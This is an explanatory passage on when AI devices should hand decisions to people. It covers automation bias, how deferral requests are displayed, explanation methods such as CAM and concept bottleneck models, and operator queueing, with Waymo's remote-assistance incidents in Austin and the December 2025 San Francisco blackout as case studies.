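Waymo's cars had made similar mistakes before. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a software defect that made cars stop for a school bus and then drive off too early. Waymo had updated the software by November 2025. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that on 9 November 2026 the agency began examining whether that update was adequate, because most of the incidents happened after it. Waymo replied that it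 had improved its cars and had received no citations since March.

The software defect doesn't explain the agent's answer. One wrong answer also doesn't show that agents make such cars less safe, because nobody outside the companies knows how many mistakes the agents prevent. All seven companies refused to tell Markey's office how often their agents intervene. Waymo checks whether its agents' answers are correct, but it didn't give an error rate in its letter.

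### How handing over changes the answers

A device that selects cases also changes the mix of cases that a person sees. In a test of another watch, *Atrial Fibrillation Detection With an Analog Smartwatch* reports that the program classed the recording as noise for 13% of patients with atrial fibrillation but for less than 1% of those with a normal rhythm. If a person received these recordings, atrial fibrillation would be far more common in them than among patients in general.

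*Too Much of the Same* (2026) tested whether such a mix affects people. When one category was more common than the other in training, every learning-to-defer method in the experiments also handed people an uneven mix of cases. In the user study, people who received an uneven mix were less accurate on the more common category. An exploratory analysis found that they were also more likely to switch wrongly to the other answer after a long run of identical ones. At the parts camera, an operator who has tapped "nut" twelve times in a row might call the thirteenth nut a bolt.

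This result undermines a common assumption in the design of handover rules, that a person's accuracy on a case doesn't depend on what else the device sends. Changing the threshold may also change the operator's accuracy, so the developer would have to measure it again.

#### Rare requests and lost practice

If a camera on a remote pipeline sends a person two cases a month, that person sees 24 a year, perhaps too few to stay familiar with them. In the online survey of watch tracings, median accuracy was 56% among people who read fewer than one ECG a week and 80% among those who read 25 to 50. Part of that difference must come from training, because experienced doctors read more ECGs than students do. Still, a better network sends fewer and harder cases, so the person gets less practice.

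#### Missing context

The operator's tablet shows one picture of a part, but not its weight, its other side or the parts before it. In the Austin case, an agent hundreds of miles away had to judge a scene that the car's sensors had been tracking since before it stopped. The NTSB doesn't describe the agent's view. If it was a still image, the flashing lights might have been dark at that moment, although the extended stop arms should have been visible. When a device can't supply the context, the best remedy may be to ask someone on site.

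#### Time pressure

Waymo writes in its letter that a request usually takes seconds and that it measures agents by both correctness and handling time. Measuring handling time gives agents a reason to answer before they have looked closely. The studies above don't vary the time limit, so a factory can't use them to estimate how many more mistakes to expect if it cuts the operator's time from a minute to ten seconds.

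#### Deference to the machine

People sometimes adopt an AI's suggestion without looking for further information, a tendency called automation bias. Vaccaro and colleagues list this as one explanation for the losses they found, along with the opposite tendency to ignore good suggestions. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* also warns that showing radiologists the network's result can bias them.

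AI-in-the-loop inference may reduce the problem, because the operator knows from the request that the network is unsure. But if the tablet lists the network's guess, "bolt", before "nut", a hurried operator may still tap "bolt", and the system then records that guess as a human judgement. The parts camera could hide its guess until the operator has answered. The online survey similarly hid the watch's diagnosis by cropping it out of every tracing.

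### Remedies

Double reading, with two cardiologists and a third to settle disagreements, has the best results here. Errors on watch tracings fell to about 22 in 824. The study doesn't report an error rate for one cardiologist alone, so the benefit of the extra readers is unknown. A factory would also have to pay for at least two answers per request, which is hard to justify for washers but may be reasonable for a school bus.

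There is only weak evidence that people improve with practice within a session. Among the 107 survey participants who read all 50 tracings, median accuracy rose from 60% on the first five to 80% on the last five, a difference of one tracing. The shares of atrial fibrillation and normal rhythm that participants recognised each rose by only 6 percentage points. Everyone also saw the tracings in the same order, so the last five may have been easier.

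Telling people whether they were right may help more. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyses the 74 papers behind the work of Vaccaro and colleagues and finds that most of the experiments gave participants little chance to learn. In those that revealed the outcome, the combination of person and AI had somewhat better results. The reanalysis describes this finding as tentative and recommends experiments that vary feedback directly. An operator at the belt gets this feedback only if someone later measures the part or an assembly machine jams.

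Companies that use remote assistance rely mainly on training and checks. Waymo says it recertifies agents every six months and, after a mistake, immediately withdraws the agent's certification until they complete more training. Tesla says it audits random requests and takes agents off duty for coaching if they lack knowledge. Neither company reports in its letter whether these measures reduced errors.

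*Too Much of the Same* proposes warning people that the cases they receive may be unevenly distributed, or designing handover rules that account for the effect, but its user study tested neither. A factory could also mix in some of the random checks it already needs to find mistakes the network makes with high confidence. These checks would give the operator regular practice and a more ordinary mix of parts, but also more work. If a colleague measured some of the parts with a gauge, the operator would also get feedback.

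## What the interface shows and whether asking makes the network explainable

The parts camera's network turns 9,216 pixels into perhaps 64 internal numbers, and those into three probabilities. The operator can't use the 64 numbers, so when the network is unsure, the tablet has to present a question about a part. Schöning and Westerkamp describe this step as translating the network's high-dimensional representation into a problem description that a person can understand. They point to existing ways of visualising why a network produced its output, but say that fitting these to users' needs takes more research.

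### Four ways to ask about the same part

For the part with probabilities of 0.66 for "bolt", 0.24 for "nut" and 0.10 for "washer", the tablet could show a request for confirmation ("Is this a bolt?"), a short list ("Bolt, nut or neither?") or an open question ("What is this?"). The camera could also leave the whole task to the operator, who would take the part from the tray and put it in a bin.

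| Request | What it tells the operator | What it hides | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | The most likely label | The other labels and how close they are | Two buttons |
| Short list | The labels that remain plausible | Which of them is most likely | A few buttons |
| Open question | That the network is unsure | All the labels | A keyboard or microphone, and software to interpret the answer |
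| Full handover | That the network is unsure | All the labels | Access to the part |

A "yes" to the first question settles the classification. After a "no", the camera still has to choose between nut and washer, and nut is only 71% likely (0.24 out of the remaining 0.34). A coin would probably end up in the nut bin too, because the operator would correctly answer "no". A second question would prevent this, but it would give the operator more work. A confirmation can also combine two questions. In Austin, the Waymo car asked whether it was looking at a school bus with active signals, and a "no" could have meant either that the vehicle wasn't a school bus or that its signals were off.

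The best length for a list depends on the person. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) uses two simple models of a person with a list. An expert verifier finds the right label whenever the list contains it, and a random guesser picks any label on the list. If the network's probabilities are calibrated, the two would do this well on the example part:

| List | Expert verifier | Random guesser |
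|---|---|---|
| Bolt | 66% | 66% |
| Bolt, nut | 90% | 45% |
| Bolt, nut, washer | 100% | 33% |

A longer list of labels helps an expert but harms someone who is guessing. The same operator can be close to an expert when grease has made the network unsure, and close to guessing when the picture is blurred. An option such as "neither" lets an expert reject a list that lacks the right label.

With an open question, the operator can answer "coin", which would not be on a list of known parts. But typing takes longer than tapping, and the software has to match "M8 hex" to "bolt". Full handover makes most sense when the picture doesn't show enough to identify the part, since the operator can turn the part over. The camera's log then contains the result only if the operator enters it.

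On a slow link, the picture takes much longer to send than the text. A camera on a remote pipeline might send 1,000 bits per second. At that rate, two labels and their probabilities fit into 4 bytes and take 0.03 seconds, but an uncompressed picture of 96 by 96 pixels takes 74 seconds. Cropping it to the middle 48 by 48 pixels reduces this to 18 seconds but may remove context that the operator needs. If the operator is standing next to the part, the device can leave out the picture.

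### Whether to show the network's guess

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested what to display when a network defers. They asked 198 people whether photographs from wildlife cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. Each person judged 80 photographs on which a network was unsure. With each photograph, the survey displayed the network's prediction, a notice that the network had deferred, both or neither.

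| Display | People's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Neither | 58.4% |
| Notice only | 61.9% |
| Prediction only | about 57% |
| Both | about 59% |

The last two figures follow from other averages in the results. Bondi and colleagues suspect that the notice made people expect a difficult picture and concentrate harder. If so, the benefit may fade at the belt, where the tablet shows only pictures the network was unsure about, whereas the participants saw the notice with half of their photographs.

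Displaying the prediction raised people's accuracy by 5.1 percentage points when the prediction was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when it was wrong. When people saw a wrong prediction without a notice, they were right only 41.9% of the time, which is worse than random guessing. The loss was larger than the gain because people tended to agree with the network's right predictions even without seeing them, which left less room for improvement.

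The researchers had chosen the photographs so that the network was right on exactly half of them. Whether a device should display its guess depends on that share. If r is the share of handed-over cases on which the network is right, gains and losses balance when

5.1 × r = 8.7 × (1 − r), or r = 0.63

The parts camera is right on 158 of the 200 parts it hands over, or 79%. If the operator reacted as these participants did, showing the guess would raise accuracy by about 2 points. If the camera asked only when its confidence was below 0.70, instead of below 0.90, it would hand over fewer and harder parts. Its guesses on those would be worse, so hiding them might be better. The exact break-even point won't apply in a factory, because an operator who is right 90% of the time probably pays less attention to a guess than people who do barely better than chance.

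Bondi and colleagues doubt that their pattern holds for other data, other uses or people with more expertise. They gave the same survey to two experts who work with the Serengeti photographs. The notice helped both experts, but the other effects differed somewhat.

### When a missing prediction looks like a negative one

A notice can also change the kind of mistake people make. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 clinicians descriptions of hospital patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, or none of them. The clinicians made a separate treatment decision for each condition.

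The 259 clinicians treated three patients without AI and then six with it. For those six, 125 clinicians saw a score for every condition. The other 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of every wrong score and a few right ones. The researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which scores to hide, so the deferral was nearly perfect, and about 89% of the hidden scores were wrong.

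On the conditions that the AI got wrong, clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time without AI and 50% when they saw the wrong score. Hiding the score recovered part of the loss. But clinicians who saw the message withheld necessary treatment significantly more often than clinicians without AI, especially if they had never used AI in their practice. Jabbour and colleagues note that withholding a necessary treatment may harm these patients more than giving an unnecessary one.

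Some clinicians may have taken the missing score as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition. If this is the explanation, a warning in the instructions doesn't prevent the mistake, because they had all ticked a box confirming that the AI's prediction could be positive or negative.

The risk is greatest when there are several questions about one picture. For example, if an inspection camera reports "scratch: no", "dent: yes" and "crack: you decide", an inspector might miss more cracks than without the camera. The tablet could instead show the crack question on a separate screen, without the other results, although this experiment didn't test that.

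### Lists that grow when the network is less sure

Prediction sets, described earlier, are short when the network is confident and longer when it isn't. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, tested them in a randomised trial of 450 people. Each person did one of three tasks: naming an object that appeared for 0.22 seconds, choosing the emotion in an online comment, or classifying a name in a sentence. A third of the participants had no help, a third saw the network's three most likely labels, and a third saw a prediction set. The researchers matched the two kinds of list to contain the right label about equally often.

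People were more accurate with prediction sets than with fixed lists in all three tasks. In the emotion task, accuracy was 59.1% with prediction sets and 55.4% with fixed lists. A separate group that saw longer prediction sets (2.77 labels on average instead of 2.49) had an accuracy of 56.9%. Neither kind of list consistently made people faster.

The benefit is likely to be smaller for a device that asks only when it is unsure. Prediction sets helped most when they contained a single label, and in those cases the parts camera would sort the part without asking. The participants also saw the right answer after every decision, which an operator rarely does, and they used desktop or laptop computers instead of small screens. In two of the three tasks, the network alone was more accurate than people with its help. It chose the right emotion 67.2% of the time.

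A percentage shown on the tablet can also mislead. Cresswell and colleagues told participants how likely the list was to contain the answer, for example 92%, and people chose from the list about that often. But the figure is an average over all cases, and they warn that it may not hold for those with long lists. In the earlier example, the sets missed the right label for 10 of 100 parts. If all 10 were among the 30 parts with two labels, the operator's lists would contain the right label 67% of the time, while the tablet would show 90%. The developer should measure the figure only on the parts handed to the operator.

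### Confidence figures and convincing explanations

A list also doesn't show how close the decision was. Probabilities of 0.66 and 0.24 produce the same list, "bolt or nut", as 0.50 and 0.48. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) suggests that a list may be better than a single answer with a confidence figure at conveying that several labels fit, but calls the best way for a person to use one "underdefined".

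Showing the probabilities would distinguish the two parts if the network is calibrated. The steel network's confidence was too low, so showing it would have made an inspector doubt right answers. Bondi and colleagues also cite research in which people interpreted uncertainty estimates unreliably, and suggest that a simple category such as "deferred" may be easier to understand.

Showing a prediction as a number doesn't necessarily protect people from wrong advice. Jabbour and colleagues showed clinicians wrong predictions as scores from 0 to 100 on a coloured bar, and the clinicians' accuracy fell by 12 percentage points. No group in the experiment saw labels without scores, so it's unclear whether the scores made the advice more or less persuasive than labels would have.

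Explanations have a similar problem. In *Human-Centered Explainable AI for TinyML Edge Devices*, Dehghani, Thakker and colleagues (2026) summarise studies of medical and other systems in which explanations influenced how much people relied on the AI, and warn that poor explanations can lead to over-reliance and wrong judgements. Even a correct explanation could have this effect. If the network mistakes a coin for a washer because of its round rim, highlighting the rim in the picture shows the true reason but also makes "washer" look more plausible.

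Asking operators whether explanations make them trust the camera more would be a poor test of whether explanations help. *Requirements for Explainability and Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Collaborative Work* (Theis, Jentzsch and colleagues, 2023) describes the evidence on whether explainability increases trust as inconclusive. More trust would help only if operators accepted more right guesses without accepting as many more wrong ones. A factory can measure both rates with and without explanations.

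### Three meanings of "explainable"

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, quoted by Theis and colleagues, defines explainability as giving people understandable and relevant information about how an AI application arrives at its results. For the parts camera, that could mean explaining why the network answered "bolt", explaining why it was unsure, or recording who decided what. Schöning and Westerkamp claim that asking makes a device explainable, but how well that claim holds depends on which of these is meant.

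Asking a person for help doesn't explain the network's answer. The question "Is this a bolt?" contains the network's guess but no reason for it. The camera sorts 800 of the parts without asking, so asking doesn't help anyone understand those decisions, including the 8 mistakes.

A request partly explains the network's uncertainty. The list "bolt or nut" shows which labels the network can't separate. If the camera also has a detector for unfamiliar inputs, one extra bit can indicate which score triggered the request, and the tablet can display "could be two types" or "unlike any known part". Neither message shows whether the cause is grease, a shadow or the angle.

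Asking helps most by leaving a record, because the question and the answer both pass through software that can store them. The log should contain the picture, the probabilities, the answer and the time. It should also contain the operator's identity, the threshold, the network's version, the action the device took and everything that was on the screen. Without a record of the screen, nobody can later tell whether the operator made an independent judgement or only confirmed the network's guess.

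Storage is a minor obstacle. The pictures for 200 requests take up 1.8 megabytes, more than a typical microcontroller can store, so the tablet has to keep them. A log of all 1,000 decisions without pictures needs only 40 kilobytes, at 40 bytes per entry. Unlike a log of requests, it would include the parts that the camera sorted without asking.

Raees, Meijerink and colleagues (2024), in *From Explainable to Interactive AI*, object that most explainable AI leaves the user passive. They count an interaction as intentional only if the user starts it and stays in control. By that standard, an operator who only answers the camera's questions is still passive. A button for requesting an explanation of any sorted part would give the operator more control, but the device would need a way to generate those explanations.

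### Heatmaps of what influenced the answer

A saliency map, or heatmap, colours the parts of a picture that influenced the network's answer. One of the simplest methods is class activation mapping (CAM). It works for networks that average their internal numbers over all positions in the picture and then multiply the averages by weights to get the score for each label. Because this last step only adds and multiplies, one can calculate how much each position contributed to a score:

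contribution = (w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w_K a_K) / N

Here a₁ to a_K are the internal numbers at that position, w₁ to w_K are the label's weights, and N is the number of positions. Apart from a constant, the contributions add up to the raw score. For the example part, with raw scores of 2.0 for "bolt" and 1.0 for "nut", they might look like this:

| Region | Bolt | Nut | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-sided head | 0.9 | 1.1 | −0.2 |
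| Shaft, partly in shadow | 1.0 | −0.2 | 1.2 |
| Background | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Total | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The heatmap for "bolt" highlights the head and the shaft about equally. The map of differences is more useful to an operator choosing between two labels, because it shows that only the shaft supports "bolt" over the other label. It also explains part of the uncertainty, since a clearer shaft would have widened the gap between the two labels' scores.

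This takes very little computation. If the network's last layer has 8 by 8 positions with 64 numbers each, two maps need about 8,000 multiplications and the numbers occupy 4 kilobytes. Other methods are much more demanding. Grad-CAM also needs gradients, which measure how the score would respond to small changes in the internal numbers, and Dehghani and colleagues class it as unsuitable for a microcontroller. LIME and RISE run the network on many altered copies of the picture. With 1,000 copies, the smaller of the two boards described earlier would need almost five minutes and 7.3 joules for one explanation, about 5,000 times the energy needed to send the picture.

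Dehghani and colleagues compared 67 versions of the simpler heatmaps on a network that sorts pictures of skin lesions into seven categories. To measure fidelity, they blurred the most highlighted squares first and recorded how fast the score fell, then started from a blurred picture and restored those squares first. To measure stability, they shifted each picture slightly, added noise and compared the new map with the old one.

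| Map | Fidelity | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Full CAM, 7 by 7 positions | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Positions above 60% of the scale | 0.73 | about 0.85 |
| Positions above 90% of the scale | 0.51 | 0.93 |
| Strongest position only | 0.45 | 0.94 |
| One value for the whole picture | 0.05 | 1.00 |

The last map is perfectly stable because it is the same everywhere, which also makes it useless. A developer who measured only stability would choose it. The fidelity scores are relative to the 67 versions, so a map that scores 0.94 is close to the best of them, not 94% correct.

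The framework is meant to help developers choose a method for a given chip and group of users. A language model proposes methods, fixed rules remove those that don't fit, and the model picks from the versions that no other version beats on fidelity, stability and resource use together. The model chose the full CAM for all three sets of priorities, along with two simpler maps for two of them. For the clinical priorities, the rules require the version with the highest fidelity, so the rules determined the result rather than the model.

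The paper estimates that the full CAM needs about 28 kilobytes of working memory and that a chip with 512 kilobytes would have 184 left for explanations. Its timings come from another computer, not a microcontroller, and no doctors or patients judged the heatmaps. The network was right on only 67% of test pictures, so about a third of the heatmaps explained a wrong answer.

The chip's limits hardly matter for the parts camera, because the camera already sends the picture to the tablet, which can run a copy of the network and calculate any of these maps. The copy must use the same weights and rounding as the original, or it may explain an answer that the camera didn't give. A device with its own small screen and no connection is limited to CAM.

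### What would have made the network sure

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have to be different for the result to change. Theis and colleagues define it for the network's answers, such as the changes that would turn "bolt" into "nut". It can also explain a request for help by identifying the smallest change that would bring the uncertainty score below the threshold.

In the example, the camera asks the operator when its confidence is below 0.90. To reach that threshold, the score for "bolt" would have to rise from 2.0 to about 3.5, with the scores for "nut" and "washer" unchanged at 1.0 and 0.1. If brightening the shaft in the picture raises the score that much, the tablet can display the brightened picture next to the original to show the operator that the shadow caused the request. Moving a lamp might then prevent many similar requests.

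Finding the change takes many runs of the network. For 100 runs, the smaller board would need 29 seconds and 0.7 joules, about 500 times the energy needed to send the picture. An unrestricted search may also find tiny changes to scattered pixels that raise the confidence but mean nothing to a person. Preventing this usually takes a second network that keeps the altered pictures realistic, and that network needs additional storage.

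A version that needs less computation would try a fixed set of changes, such as brightening, sharpening and rotating the picture. Five attempts take 1.5 seconds on the smaller board. If only sharpening raises the network's confidence, the tablet can display "picture may be blurred", or the camera can take another picture before it asks anyone. Higher confidence doesn't prove that the answer is right, so a developer would have to check that the altered pictures don't make the network confident in wrong labels.

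### Questions about a single feature

Heatmaps and counterfactuals explain a network after it has been trained, while a concept bottleneck model has the explanation built in. The model first predicts concepts, which are features that people have names for, and then predicts the label from those concepts alone. For the parts camera, the concepts could be a six-sided outline, a shaft and a hole.

*Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models* (Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues, 2025) adds an "ask" output to every concept and to the final label. For the greasy part, the camera might identify the six-sided outline with high confidence and ask only "Does this part have a shaft?" If the operator answers "yes", the part is labeled a bolt. The question is easy to answer, and the log contains the reason for the label.

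When the model defers the final label, the concepts help explain why. For example, a coin has a round outline, no shaft and no hole, which matches none of the three types. A developer can add a rule that sends such combinations to the operator. The rule fails if the network confidently detects a hole in the coin, because the coin then counts as a washer. The concepts explain that label, but nothing in the model explains how the network derived the concepts from the pixels.

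The model can be small. If 64 numbers enter the last stage, three concepts with the outputs "yes", "no" and "ask" need 585 weights, and the final label needs 16 more. Most of the effort goes into labelling the training pictures, because each one needs its concepts marked as well as its type. Pugnana and colleagues train the concepts and the final label separately, which keeps the final label from distorting what the concepts mean but is known to reduce accuracy slightly.

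Letting more outputs trigger questions also increases the number of questions. If each of the three concepts triggers a request for 10% of parts, independently of the others, 27% of parts lead to at least one question. Pugnana and colleagues use a set of bird photographs with 112 concepts, where an independent rate of only 1% per concept would lead to a question for 68% of the photographs. Training includes a penalty for requests, and when Pugnana and colleagues set it very low in a test with artificial data, the model handed over every final decision.

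They report high accuracy and better explanations, but with more requests to the person. The experiments used simulated people or recorded labels, and for some of the data the researchers assumed that the person always identified the concepts correctly. An operator may well find "Does it have a shaft?" easier to answer than "Bolt or nut?", but a factory would have to try both questions on the same parts to find out.

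## What happens when many devices ask at once or nobody answers

If a company changes the lamps above 500 belts in the same week, 500 cameras running the same network meet the same unfamiliar light, and all of them start asking. The number of people needed to answer them is

load = devices × requests per device per hour × hours per answer

Suppose each of the company's 500 cameras sorts 100 parts an hour and asks an operator for help with 2% of them, and each answer takes 30 seconds. Answering then occupies an average of 500 × 2 × 30/3600 = 8.3 operators, so the company needs at least nine and might employ ten. If the new lamps make every camera ask for help with 20% of its parts, the average rises to 83.

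The yearly average barely shows this, because one such hour in 2,000 working hours raises the average load only from 8.3 to 8.4. Cameras that share a network and a new kind of lamp don't ask independently of one another. If they did, the total would nearly always stay between 900 and 1,100 requests an hour, and the average would be a good guide.

### When the load exceeds the staff

A team that is just large enough for a normal day recovers very slowly from a surge in requests. Ten operators can answer 1,200 requests an hour. During the hour with the new lamps, 10,000 arrive, so 8,800 remain at the end and the newest would wait more than seven hours. Even if an engineer then puts the old lamps back, 1,000 ordinary requests still arrive every hour, so the operators can clear only 200 old ones an hour and need 44 hours to finish the backlog.

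Requests also wait when the load is below the number of staff, because they arrive unevenly. By the standard queueing formulas, requests wait an average of 2.5 minutes for a single operator who is busy 83% of the time, but only about 9 seconds for ten equally busy operators who share one queue. This favours a call centre over one operator at each belt, although an operator at the belt can pick up the part. A shared queue doesn't help much when every camera asks for the same reason.

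### The power cut of 20 December 2025

The best-documented case involves Waymo's driverless taxis during a power outage in San Francisco. A substation fire cut power to nearly a third of the city, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. Sometimes a car also asks a remote-assistance agent to confirm that it can cross, and waits for a response.

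Waymo (2026) gave the fullest account in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. Three weeks earlier, the company had withheld the figures as trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The mayor's text message in this timeline comes from Mass Transit's *CA: Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis* (2026).

| Time | Event |
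|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | The first signals fail, but the cars have no notable trouble for several hours |
| 3:00 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| 5:00 p.m. | Confirmation requests rise far above their usual number, and answers slow down |
| 5:46 p.m. | The mayor texts Waymo's chief executive that a car is blocking a fire truck |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service and speeds up parking and recalling the cars |
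| Next day | Service resumes, except where the power is still off |

Waymo reported in a public statement, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It blamed the delays on a backlog created by a spike in confirmation requests. Dark signals alone don't explain the spike, since the cars had been crossing them for hours. Waymo hasn't explained what changed around five o'clock. Heavier traffic may have contributed, as may nightfall, since the sun set just before five.

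While the cars' requests were backed up, so were phone calls to Waymo. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called the company's line for emergency services 31 times and that one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports that Waymo's cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters responding to two fires.

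### Conflicting counts and causes

Waymo counted 1,593 stops among the 829 cars it had driving in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., or about two stops per car. SFCTA writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that is closer to the number of stops than the number of cars. The regulator's definition covers any stop of at least two minutes in which a car can't proceed without outside help. Waymo adds that some of these stops had other causes, such as congestion, and that over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself.

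San Francisco's supervisors questioned Waymo at City Hall on 2 March 2026. CBS News reported in *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions* that 63 cars stopped in intersections and waited for human commands. According to SFCTA, 63 is the number of cars that people had to retrieve. SFCTA's account fits Waymo's filing, because less than 4% of 1,593 is at most 63. Some of those cars had parked out of the way of traffic, so the number that blocked an intersection is unknown.

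CBS News also reports that the cars lost contact with their base when 5G mobile coverage failed, but it doesn't attribute this claim to Waymo. The company's written accounts mention only the backlog. The difference matters because extra agents can't help a car with no connection. Lost coverage should have reduced the number of requests reaching the agents, whereas Waymo reports a surge. Both accounts could be true if coverage failed on some streets while cars on others overloaded the agents.

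Soon after the power cut, Bryant Walker Smith considered both explanations in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* and added a third possibility, that the agents answered but the cars rejected their advice.

### Seventy agents for 3,000 cars

In February 2026, Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reported about 70 agents on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one agent for every 43 cars. The median one-way connection delay was about 150 milliseconds for agents in the United States and 250 milliseconds for those abroad.

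The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey criticises the longer delay and cites research that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous. But Waymo's agents advise the cars rather than steer them. For a car already stopped at a junction, an extra tenth of a second matters far less than several minutes in a queue.

Waymo says only that an answer takes seconds on average, so this example uses assumed figures. If an agent needs 30 seconds per answer, 70 agents can give 140 answers a minute, which is enough for each of the 3,000 cars to ask 2.8 times an hour. If 800 cars in a blackout each asked every two minutes, they would send 400 requests a minute, and answering them would take 200 agents.

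The queue eventually stops growing because waiting cars don't send new requests. If each car drives for two minutes between an answer and its next request, 140 answers a minute keep only 280 cars moving. The other 520 are stopped, 70 of them with an agent and 450 in the queue, and each stop lasts an average of 3.7 minutes.

The real surge must have been milder than the one in this example, where the cars would make about 8,400 stops of more than two minutes in one hour. Waymo recorded 1,593 such stops in eleven hours. Either Waymo's cars asked much less often, or fewer of them were on the road at once.

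Nobody outside Waymo can replace the assumed figures with real ones. Waymo wrote to Senator Markey that a car asks in an "ambiguous situation", sometimes even when it could confidently proceed. In its published accounts, Waymo doesn't specify which measurement or threshold triggers a request. It could be an uncertainty score or a fixed rule, such as asking for confirmation at certain dark signals.

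A regulator could not calculate the agents' workload from request rates alone, which all seven companies withheld from Markey's office. Waymo writes that its cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an agent answers, so those requests take little of the agents' time. To calculate the workload, the regulator needs the minutes of agents' work per hour of driving, on an ordinary day and on the worst day so far.

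### Reducing the load

In the assumed example, any one of these changes would bring the number of requests down to what the agents can answer, or the number of answers up to match:

| Quantity | Assumed | Needed |
|---|---|---|
| Agents on duty | 70 | 200 |
| Cars on the road | 800 | 280 |
| Time per answer | 30 seconds | 10.5 seconds |
| Time between one car's requests | 2 minutes | 5.7 minutes |

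Reserve staff are the simplest remedy, but 130 extra agents would have little to do on most days. They would also have to start quickly, since in December only 55 minutes passed between the surge and the end of service. At the hearing, a Waymo director said the company can add agents when demand rises, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). Another representative couldn't say how many staff were hired for such surges.

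Zoox, another robotaxi company, wrote to Markey that it monitors how busy its agents are and makes fewer cars available if necessary. This avoids paying for idle staff but takes effect slowly in a sudden emergency. A car that leaves service still has to drive somewhere, perhaps through the same dark junctions.

Hurrying the agents is riskier, because a quick wrong answer can be worse than a slow one. In Austin, a vehicle illegally passed a school bus after an agent answered "No."

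Giving the cars more context addresses the cause of the surge. Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out, so cars there ask about dark traffic signals less often. One person's decision then replaces hundreds of nearly identical confirmations. An internal alert also warns staff when such requests suddenly increase. However, the marker helps only with blackouts, and someone has to anticipate any other condition that could cause a surge.

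A priority queue changes who waits but doesn't reduce the load. If 20 of the 450 queued cars are blocking a junction or a fire truck, the agents can deal with those first, within about a minute. Waymo told the hearing that it had created a triage system. Smith suspects that poor sorting and reassignment of requests can make delays much longer than a shortage of agents alone would. He also points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so agents may have to free one particular car before those behind it can move, which a queue in order of arrival doesn't take into account.

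### A threshold that depends on the queue

Chow's rule, described earlier, compares the risk of an error with a fixed cost of asking. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, let that cost depend on how many cases are already waiting. In each round, their system pays

cost = c_hold × B + c_exp × A + c_e × (1 − A) × (1 − Y)

B is the number of cases in the queue. A is 1 if the system asks an expert and 0 if it uses the model's answer, and Y is 1 if the model's answer is right. The three prices are for each round a case waits, each expert answer and each error. The best rule is to ask when the expected cost of an error is greater than the expert's fee plus the cost of all the extra waiting that one more request causes.

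At the factory's prices, an error costs 50 cents and an answer costs 2 cents. Suppose one operator, who is always right, answers a request every 30 seconds, and each part costs 1 cent for every 30 seconds it waits. A new request behind B others costs 2 + (B + 1) cents, as long as no later request joins the queue.

| Parts already waiting | Cost of asking | The camera asks if its confidence is below |
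|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 cents | 94% |
| 10 | 13 cents | 74% |
| 20 | 23 cents | 54% |
| 31 | 34 cents | never asks |

With 31 parts waiting, the limit would be 32%, and the camera would never ask, because the largest of three probabilities is always at least a third. If more requests keep arriving, each one also delays those behind it, so the camera should stop asking with even fewer parts waiting.

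The system has to estimate how accurate the model is at each level of confidence from the experts' answers, which arrive late and cover only the cases it hands over. If the model got a few early cases right by luck, the system might stop handing over cases at that level of confidence, and its estimate would stay too high. Saketos and colleagues therefore use a cautiously low estimate of accuracy until enough answers have arrived.

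They tested the method with language models on mathematical and medical questions. In a run of 50,000 medical questions, accounting for the queue made no difference when the experts kept up, but was essential for keeping costs low when they fell behind.

The experiments assume that experts are always right, and the theory assumes that every round draws from the same mix of cases, which a power cut would change. As the queue grows, the rule makes the device accept answers it would normally send to an expert, when unfamiliar conditions may have made its confidence misleading. TCUQ's moving threshold has a similar weakness. This risk may be acceptable for bolts, but an error in a car can be so much worse than a delay that the rule would barely loosen as the queue grew, so the car would need a safe place to wait.

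### When no answer comes

When nobody answers, the parts camera sends the part to a bin for unsorted parts, which can fill up. If the new lamps make the camera ask about 20 parts an hour and all of them go unanswered, a 50-part bin fills in two and a half hours. The camera then has to stop the belt or start guessing.

Vehicle companies describe their fallbacks in the letters to Markey. Aurora's trucks are supposed to make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if an agent doesn't respond. Motional's cars come to a controlled stop if they lose the connection, and the company can send staff to the scene. Waymo writes that its cars can keep driving without a connection until they find a suitable place to pull over.

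In December, however, some of Waymo's cars stayed at dark intersections while they waited for confirmation. This may be because the fallback covers a broken connection but not a working connection to an overloaded team. A time limit would cover both cases. For example, after 60 seconds without an answer, the car would act as if no agent were available and look for a place to pull over.

Smith wants a minimum standard for what counts as a safe stop. Under the industry's classification, a level 4 vehicle must be able to reach safety without human help, while a level 3 vehicle may rely on a person to take over. He says a car that pauses in a live lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs in level 3.

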